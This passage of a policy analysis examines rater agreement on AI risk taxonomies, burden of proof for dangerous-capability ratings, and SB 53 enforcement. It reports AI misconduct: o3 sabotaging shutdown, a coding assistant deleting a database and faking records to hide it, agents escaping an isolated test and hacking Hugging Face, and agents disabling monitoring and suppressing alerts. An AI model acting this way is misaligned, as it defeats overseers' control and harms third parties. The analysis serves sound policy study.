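Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what influences the response to cyber incidents, gives the formula:

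kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both raters assigned their labels at random, they would both choose "loss of control" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and "something else" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the usual scale for interpreting kappa, 0.375 is only "fair".

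Kappa is unstable for very rare events, such as catastrophes. Suppose two raters review 100 incidents and each apply a rare label to two. If they have one labeled incident in common, they agree on 98% of the cases and kappa is 0.49. Kappa rises to 1 if they label the same two incidents and falls slightly below zero if they have none in common. A useful test therefore needs many cases that might deserve the rare label, and researchers may have to invent them.

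### What happens when professionals rate software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A rater fills in eight fields, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Many companies use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first. CVSS has written definitions, a fixed list of questions and official examples, much like the system many people want for AI threats.

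For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS in their work. Each rated four of eight common flaws and weaknesses. The researchers focused on three fields and measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is close to 0 when answers are as scattered as random ones and 1 when everyone agrees.

| Field | Flaw | How participants split | Finn's coefficient |
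|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Flaw in the Chrome browser | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack vector | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| User interaction | Malicious link that the victim must click | 76% required, 24% none | 0.25 |
| User interaction | Malicious code stored on a website | 58% required, 42% none | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five different flaws | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

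Much of the disagreement came from ambiguity rather than vagueness. A malicious PDF may arrive by email, but the flaw is in the program that opens it on the victim's computer, so "network" and "local" are both sensible answers. Similarly, whether just visiting an infected website counts as interaction depends on what "interaction" means. The official guidance specified which reading to use in both cases, but it was spread over three documents, and about 30% of the participants had never read them.

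Scope was worse. This field records whether an attacker can use a flaw in one component to damage things beyond that component's security boundary. One participant said that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses".

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity of at least one flaw, for example from medium to high. For each flaw, between 34% and 56% changed their rating. Participants disagreed with their own earlier ratings almost as much as they disagreed with one another. They had not simply become more cautious, since 27 ratings went up and 24 went down.

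These results probably overstate the problem for a typical flaw. Wunder and colleagues chose fields that experienced users said caused arguments, and for the second survey they picked flaws that people had rated less consistently in the first. But they also cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi in which seven of the ten flaws were chosen at random, and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the main American database.

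Participants' years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how well they did, although an earlier study had found that experience helped. Most participants knew that ratings differed from person to person, and most still found the system useful. That view is reasonable if a team uses a score to start a discussion about what to repair first, but it would be harder to defend if a fine depended on the score.

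A single organisation can at least score consistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared scores for flaws with identical descriptions and found that the software company Oracle scored them consistently. This is encouraging for a developer that wants its staff to apply a threshold the same way, but it is little evidence of whether the developer and a regulator would agree.

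### Agreement about AI incidents and risks

Tests of AI taxonomies are fewer and smaller, and some well-known projects have not published any. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. The team reports 91% agreement between two people, but on which articles to include, not on how to classify the risks. *AIR 2024* describes how the researchers extracted and grouped risks but doesn't report how often they agreed. Leung and colleagues used a stronger method, with three people separately coding every threat–product pair, but put the agreement statistics in a supplement.

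The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm and near harm involving AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) describes what the database's editors learned from more than 750 incidents. For one of the taxonomies applied to the database, clearer definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them. The paper attributes this partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. It gives no measure of agreement, so readers cannot tell how large the remaining differences are.

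The editors also had trouble deciding what one incident is. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. Anyone applying a rule about harm from a "single incident", such as California's, has to make the same decision.

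Researchers who have measured agreement about AI threats have found that it ranges from moderate to perfect. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people used a taxonomy of AI security incidents to tag five cases. Their tags overlapped by an average of 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags people share by the number of different tags they used between them. They disagreed most about how to classify the harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. When the researchers had ChatGPT tag the incidents, its tags overlapped with the human coders' by only about 0.55.

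In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and one other person sorted 20 AI failures into six classes and agreed on every one, for a kappa of 1. The second person saw only the definitions and the incident descriptions, which makes the agreement more convincing. But the sample is small, and two people who tend to disagree about one case in seven would still agree on all 20 about 5% of the time. The cases were also failures like invented legal citations and a slow voice assistant, where the facts are probably easier to establish than whether a model deceived its developer.

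In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security measures from 0 to 3. They gave exactly the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one point of each other in 96.7%. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 with one common set of weights and 0.73 with another. The same scores therefore count as either "moderate" or "substantial" agreement on the usual scale, depending on the weights. The assessors disagreed mainly when a document described a safeguard but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. Assessors could have the same difficulty with AI companies' published promises.

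A one-point difference is tolerable when a company is looking for weak spots, but not when it separates "no duty" from "duty". Clear labels for severity would help, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that only 36 of 210 AI safety benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm. Only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for their levels.

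### Lists for thinking and lists for duties

Builders of broad taxonomies have a good defence against much of this criticism. A team trying to think of everything that could go wrong at a water plant doesn't need exclusive categories. It loses a few minutes if "cyberattack" and "loss of control" both lead it to the same weakness, but it may miss the weakness altogether if neither does. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist when designing a product, and overlap is harmless for that purpose, perhaps even helpful.

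When a category triggers a duty, different people applying it to similar cases need to reach similar answers. Suppose two developers have nearly identical incidents in which a model defeats their monitoring, and only one decides that California's law requires a report. Even though both acted honestly, the state's records would show a problem at only one company.

This reply is right about reliability, but it doesn't show that legal categories must be exclusive. An attack on a water utility could trigger one duty because it disrupted critical infrastructure and another because it injured people, and the developer can carry out both. Overlap becomes a problem if the duties conflict, or if officials add up the incidents in each category and count the attack twice.

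People can also move a taxonomy from one use to the other without testing it again. Slattery and colleagues suggest their repository could help regulators give practical meaning to vague terms such as "high-risk AI systems". It could supply examples, but without evidence that outsiders can apply its categories consistently, a regulator should not make a company's duties depend on which subdomain a risk falls into. The same applies to the three-band scale for loss of control and to scores for companies' safety frameworks.

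### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Double coding means that two people label the same cases separately and compare their answers. It has some of the best results when they use their disagreements to improve the written rules. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two people labelled about a fifth of 156 service failures by cause, discussed their differences and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled the failures. When the researchers had 31 of the failures labelled again, kappa was 0.89, with a plausible range from 0.75 to 1. This shows that people can reach high agreement on four well-described technical causes, but categories that depend on words like "meaningful" may be harder. The paper does not compare this result with agreement under the first draft of the rules, so we can't tell how much the revision helped.

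Worked examples may also help raters agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. Each completed two practice examples and then answered detailed questions, and the researchers calculated severity bands from the answers. Pairs of raters got the same band 92.3% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance, and the study had no comparison group without practice examples, so the questions or the calculation may explain the agreement as much as the practice does.

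The CVSS survey offers weaker evidence in the same direction. People who consulted the official documents while rating did about 0.4 standard deviations better than those who did not, though this may be because careful people are more likely to consult them. Wunder and colleagues recommend putting fuller guidance into the online calculator, which 77% of participants already used, but they did not test this change.

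Examples can also spread mistakes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes a method in which annotators look at how earlier annotators labelled similar incidents, which should make labels more consistent. But if the first annotator wrongly blamed a failure on poor training data, later annotators may do the same, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The method partly guards against this by recording the reasons for each label and whether a cause is known or only potential, so that a later editor can find and correct doubtful labels.

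Decision trees have less direct support. A tree replaces one broad judgement with a series of narrower questions, and the SSVC system uses one to decide how urgently to deal with a software flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared SSVC's results with CVSS scores and found kappa values of about zero. The two systems measure different things, so the result is a reason not to substitute one for the other. It doesn't show whether two people who follow the same tree reach the same answer. A tree could also move the disagreement to its individual questions. If one of them is "Was there meaningful human oversight?", raters will still disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

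Legislators could test whether people apply a definition the same way before it takes effect. They could write 40 short cases, many of them borderline, and have 20 engineers and lawyers separately decide which ones a developer must report. Half would get only the text of the law, and the other half would also get worked examples that were not among the 40. Suppose the first group split six to four over whether checking on a model twice a day counts as oversight. If the second group mostly agreed with one another, legislators would know to include the examples in the official guidance. If the second group also split, legislators would need to rewrite the wording on oversight.

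## Who must prove what when the evidence is inconclusive

Assessors can agree on what a threshold means and on every test result, but still disagree about what to do when the results don't show whether a model has crossed it. The developer either treats the model as dangerous until it can show that the model is safe, or as safe until somebody shows that the model is dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

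### Two defaults

A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues for precaution on the grounds that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm would be severe. It accepts that early measures rest on limited evidence and are therefore more likely to be counterproductive. For some risks, however, it recommends waiting until more is known about the relevant capabilities, since the worry may turn out to be unfounded.

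*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against several people who call for AI policy to be based on evidence. Martin Casado, a technology investor, wrote an essay called *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Seventeen authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, argued that too little evidence of discrimination by AI existed to justify new policy, so the demand for evidence extends beyond catastrophic risks. The paper also places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor near this group. Both contributed to the international report, so the two camps overlap.

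The best argument against requiring proof that a model isn't dangerous is that such proof may be impossible to provide. Testers can show that a model has a skill but can't use a low score to show that it lacks one. If suspicion is enough to put a model in a dangerous category and only proof can take it out, the category will keep growing. Developers will spend money on safeguards that protect nobody, and honest users will lose access to useful tools. Officials may also start ignoring warnings after enough false alarms.

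*Pitfalls* replies that insisting too strongly on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. The companies hold much of the relevant information, and a developer that must add costly safeguards only after someone proves a danger has little reason to look for one.

This reply is stronger for some duties than for others. A duty to report incidents, like the one in SB 53, is a light burden and produces evidence, so legislators don't need to prove much before imposing it. A ban on releasing a model is a much heavier burden, so it's reasonable to ask for better evidence first.

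### High without definitive evidence

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat it as High in biology and chemistry. The company acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for High.

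Its main reason was that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each recent improvement might look minor, but several together could carry a model across the line. The test results pointed in different directions:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that had gone wrong | No better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40% |
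| 108 questions on faulty laboratory procedures | The best score of the models compared, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | Four correct, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model |
| Outside specialists trying to design new biological threats | No significant help beyond existing resources |
| Seven experts using the model for three to five hours each | Substantial potential help, but also errors that could cost a user months |

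The third result, which looks the most alarming, comes from a comparison that favours the newer model, because the testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. The experts thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Whether that supports the High rating depends on who counts as a novice, and OpenAI's definition includes anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

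An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said he could not be sure that the model crossed the line, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the rating a "significant step".

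In May 2025, Anthropic had similarly activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had reached the threshold that required them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help.

A rating given without definitive evidence tends to last. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology three weeks after ChatGPT agent, again without such evidence. If each new model is at least as capable as the last, every successor will get the same rating until someone finds a reason to remove it. OpenAI made this default explicit in cybersecurity. It planned as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex that way.

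### Astra: from suspicion to a finding

OpenAI's suspicion about Astra lasted less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, citing internal tests and expert opinion but no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold.

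On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical and described much more of its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra took control of the target far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

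This is much better evidence than a failure to rule something out, though applying the threshold still took judgement. One of the two ways to reach Critical requires a model to exploit "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert assessments OpenAI described concerned one browser and one operating system.

Precaution worked well here. OpenAI tightened its controls before it had proof, and its suspicion was later confirmed. But one case doesn't show how often such suspicions are right, and they are unusually easy to check in cybersecurity, where testers can run an exploit to see whether it works. To find out whether a model helps novices in biology, researchers have to put novices in a laboratory for weeks. A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may therefore be uncertain only temporarily in cybersecurity but almost permanently in biology.

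OpenAI also acknowledged the drawbacks. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It warned that the extra checks could interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a water utility's engineers can't use Astra to find flaws in their own network, the safeguard may leave the city more exposed to attackers who have another model. People who ask for evidence first can cite this as a risk that the precautionary side tends to leave out.

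### A laboratory trial that both sides can cite

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of test that the biology ratings lacked. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work.

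Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

AI may have helped with individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely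 to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

Someone who wants evidence of harm first can point to the trial's main result, that AI models that outscore experts on written biology tests did not enable more novices to finish the work. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial even included models that their developers had put under precautionary safeguards, with Claude Opus 4 available throughout and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks.

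Someone who favours precaution can point to the trial's low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of participants to complete the sequence without AI and 40% with it. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds or has no effect. A trial this weak would give a non-significant result 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. After learning only that the result was not significant, the reader should still give the doubling a 40% chance, since 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) is about 0.4. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the group without AI, would lower this further, but not to near zero.

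The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This matters because a determined attacker could continue past eight weeks. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so real attackers would face obstacles that the participants did not.

Both readings are fair, because the trial neither showed that the models were dangerous nor ruled it out. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will change. A null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it is still a good reason not to infer laboratory skill from a written test.

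### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what the choice of default does. Suppose safeguards would cost a developer and its users $1 million a year, and would prevent an attack on a water utility that would do $100 million of damage. If *p* is the yearly chance of the attack without the safeguards, they are worth having when:

*p* × $100 million > $1 million, or *p* > 1%

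If the safeguards would stop only half of such attacks, the break-even point rises to 2%.

Suppose the evidence is compatible with any chance from 0.1% to 10%, so the expected damage is between $100,000 and $10 million a year. Nobody can show whether the chance is above or below 1%, so for people with the same evidence and the same costs, the decision depends only on the default. Someone who acts until danger is ruled out will add the safeguards, while someone who waits for proof of danger will not.

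An assessor can avoid relying on a default by judging how likely the high figure is. Suppose for simplicity that the true chance is either 0.1% or 10%. The safeguards are worth having if the assessor thinks there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that the high figure is right. Because this threshold is low, precaution is often the better choice when the possible harm is large, though a sceptic can still in good faith put the chance below one in eleven.

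Paying for another test is often better. In the table, a worried assessor gives the high figure a 50% chance and a sceptical one gives it 5%. The perfect test always reveals which figure is right. The weak test is about as likely to detect a dangerous model as Hong and colleagues' trial was to detect a doubling, so it flags a dangerous model 36% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time.

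| | Worried assessor | Sceptical assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without a test | Add the safeguards | Do without them |
| Expected yearly cost of that choice | $1,000,000 | $595,000 |
| Expected yearly cost with a perfect test | $550,000 | $145,000 |
| Most that the perfect test is worth | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Most that the weak test is worth | Nothing | $119,000 |

The two assessors would never agree on the default, but both should pay up to $450,000 for the perfect test. The amounts match exactly only because of the figures chosen. The weak test is worth nothing to the worried assessor because she would add the safeguards whatever it found. Even after a clean result, she would estimate the expected damage at about $4 million. A cheap, insensitive test is therefore a poor way to settle this kind of dispute, even if a company repeats it many times.

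The developer still needs a default while the test is running. If it can remove the safeguards later, 25 days of precaution at $1 million a year costs about $70,000, whereas nobody can undo the poisoning of a city. This is a good argument for precaution when a decisive test is coming soon, as it was for Astra, but a much weaker one when no such test is expected and safeguards meant to be temporary will stay for years.

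The default also affects who has a financial reason to pay for testing. A developer that must keep its safeguards until it shows they are unnecessary can save money by running a good test. If safeguards were required only once someone had shown they were necessary, the same test could only cost the developer money. Since the developer has the model and the staff who know it best, this incentive is a reason to give it the burden of proof, at least for tests it can realistically carry out.

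### Saying in advance what would change the verdict

Another test won't settle much if the worried assessor can dismiss a clean result as too weak and the sceptic can dismiss an alarming one as unrealistic. One remedy is to write down beforehand which observations would matter. After the Second World War, American intelligence agencies developed a method for this, called indications and warning, to detect preparations for events such as missile launches.

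In their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the method to loss of control. They argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make the subject a national security priority, though they don't claim that the actual chance is 5%. Under the rule above, 5% is the break-even point when the harm is 20 times the cost of preventing it. The harm from a true catastrophe would be far greater than that, so they could have defended a much lower figure.

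They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour that would signal movement towards loss of control, from an indication, which is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulating people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that looks right in training but turns out wrong elsewhere
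- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found one indication of self-preservation. In its initial trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 experiments. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown made sabotage less common but did not end it in every model.

The indications then determine a warning level:

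| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real incidents, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
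| 5 | Controls that no longer work, with harm on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

The levels are harder to apply than they look. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the coding assistant that deleted a live database also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They see three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The wording for Level 4 doesn't make clear whether an event must meet all the conditions in the row or just one. The deletion was a Level 4 event if one condition is enough, but Level 3 if all are necessary, because several indicators appeared together. Verma's reversibility test also puts it below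 Level 4, since people contained the damage quickly.

The paper doesn't specify which level applies today. It reports that all seven indicators have appeared in research and in real use, and the deleted database alone seems to put the world at Level 3 or higher. It also acknowledges that control could fail in ways nobody has thought to watch for, that Level 4 systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI systems may act too fast for people to respond.

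The scale's most important omission is a fixed response for each level, so reaching a level commits nobody to anything. Raising a threat's level is also much easier than lowering it. Level 0 requires that even researchers have seen no sign of the threat, so a single published experiment could rule it out permanently. To settle who must prove what, people need to agree on what evidence would lower the level as well as what would raise it.

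A developer that rates a model High for biology because it can't rule out help to novices could publish in advance the conditions for changing that rating. It would drop the rating if a trial of an agreed size produced an interval for uplift entirely below 1.5, and confirm it if the interval was entirely above 1.5. Otherwise it would keep the safeguards and run a larger trial with its current models by a stated date. People will argue about the choice of 1.5, but they will do so before they know whom the result favours. Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.74 to 2.62 would meet neither condition, so the developer would have to keep the safeguards and run another trial.

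## How vague and narrow definitions have fared in enforcement

Publishing conditions in advance only helps if people later agree on what they mean. SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its safety framework. The clause could be read two ways, and OpenAI replied that its own wording was "ambiguous". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, and California concluded that the law did not require a report because the event fell outside one of its definitions.

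### The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required at that level, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a breach of the framework would also have broken the law, with penalties that could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

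The disputed clause, in the cybersecurity row of OpenAI's framework, can be read in two ways. The row lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for a High model, but the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear only in the adjacent description of the risk. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated those words as a condition, so that a model needs the safeguards only if it is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

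The placement of the condition supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put it in the description of the risk but did not repeat it in the duties, where an engineer would look to find out what to do. However, the description also explains what the safeguards are for, which supports OpenAI's reading, because a model that soon needs a person to tell it what to do next has less opportunity to pursue its own aims.

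Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. But the commentary on the 2025 framework included the word "probably" when it listed this duty, which suggests that a careful reader could be unsure. The Midas Project's reading seems slightly more natural.

If OpenAI's reading of the clause is right, a duty that is now legally binding depends on long-range autonomy, a capability with no agreed threshold. At the time, long-range autonomy was only on the company's list for further research, and the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It used proxy tests, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed with the results.

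The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't refute it, because even the best benchmark score might not be high enough to count as "long-range", and nobody had said what score would be. Choosing OpenAI's reading would therefore resolve the ambiguity, but "long-range" would still be vague.

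The two readings differ only for a model that is rated High in cybersecurity and lacks long-range autonomy. To rebut the Midas Project, OpenAI therefore had to be right about both the clause and the model. If it had a 70% chance of being right on each point, and the two were independent, its chance of being right on both would be 49%.

OpenAI also used opposite defaults for two capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence. For autonomy, it went without the safeguards because proxy tests had not shown the capability. The second default is hard to justify when the tests are admittedly indirect, although a company can have good reasons for treating two capabilities differently.

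It is also unclear which side an ambiguous clause should favour. In contract disputes, courts often read ambiguous wording against whoever wrote it, but when a state seeks penalties, they often read an unclear rule in the defendant's favour. Under SB 53 the defendant also wrote the rule, so there is an argument for either approach.

The Midas Project's most persuasive argument is that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, noted that the law requires little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could easily have amended one sentence in advance. Instead it gave its interpretation in a document released with the model, when that interpretation favoured a decision it had already made.

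The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official ruling on the clause appears to have followed, and California's November suit against OpenAI concerns other events.

### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

In July 2026, during a security test, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to be isolated, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that hundreds of agents coordinated their actions, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

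This attack is close to the loss of control that people worry about. Yet California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The table compares the attack with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
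| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them | The victim hosts AI models | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control | The agents acted outside OpenAI's control | Death or bodily injury |
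| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The test was apparently not designed to elicit deception | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, so the provisions in the first and third rows do not apply, however serious the break-in was.

The state has a slightly stronger argument under the provision in the second row. The attack fits two of the law's three routes to catastrophe very well and lacks only the scale of harm. The state could argue for the broader reading of this provision, under which a catastrophic risk can materialise and cause less than catastrophic harm. It would then have to show that OpenAI's testing had posed a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI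 over hacking risks*, the later lawsuit raises the possibility of attacks on power grids and hospitals. But a possible attack on a hospital is quite different from the actual attack on Hugging Face, and a court might well find that the catastrophic risk had not materialised at all.

The provision on deception comes closest, but escaping from a test environment isn't in itself deceptive. An agent that hid from OpenAI's monitoring the fact that it had escaped would be a better example, and the state alleges that the company's models try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because this was a security test.

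The state would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's own statements support some of that argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. OpenAI could answer that breaking into one software platform is weak evidence about the chance of 50 deaths. Three of the four provisions therefore leave a fairly clear gap, but the fourth is vague enough that California could have argued it covered the attack.

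A later discovery fits the fourth provision better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this by deceiving the company, the duty to report it would again depend on whether the risk had materially increased.

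Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law, Pho reports. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 is a closer comparison than SB 1047 because it had the same structure as the final law. Under that draft, a loss of control counted if it caused financial damage, and investigating an intrusion of this length almost certainly cost Hugging Face money. Deceiving the developer also counted, even if it did not increase catastrophic risk. Legislators removed this wording, which would probably have covered the attack, before they passed the law.

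They may have had a good reason, since a duty to report every loss of control that costs somebody money could produce a great many reports. The public still found out about the attack, because Hugging Face noticed it. Suppose the agents had instead entered the office network of a small water utility with no security staff, copied some files and left unnoticed, and OpenAI had found the intrusion in its own records a month later. If nobody was hurt, the company would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, and the utility's managers might never learn that their network was open to attack.

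The EU's definition of a serious incident would give a regulator more grounds to act. The regulator could argue that a break-in of this kind caused serious harm to property, or that it breached fundamental rights if the agents obtained personal data. The meaning of "serious" would still be open to dispute.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes this as a surprising reversal, because the company had opposed an AI safety bill in the state in 2024. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around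 a developer's internal security controls.

This definition is based on what a model does, and it doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so it would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The other incidents in the table are a harder test. Most come from the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against several AI companies, and the last comes from California's complaint. All are treated here as allegations, and some involve models from Anthropic.

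| Alleged incident | Covered by OpenAI's definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an Australian government health database | Yes | The agent got past a third party's controls and reached confidential data |
| Attempt to hack a university's digital library | Probably | "Could" seems to include attempts that fail |
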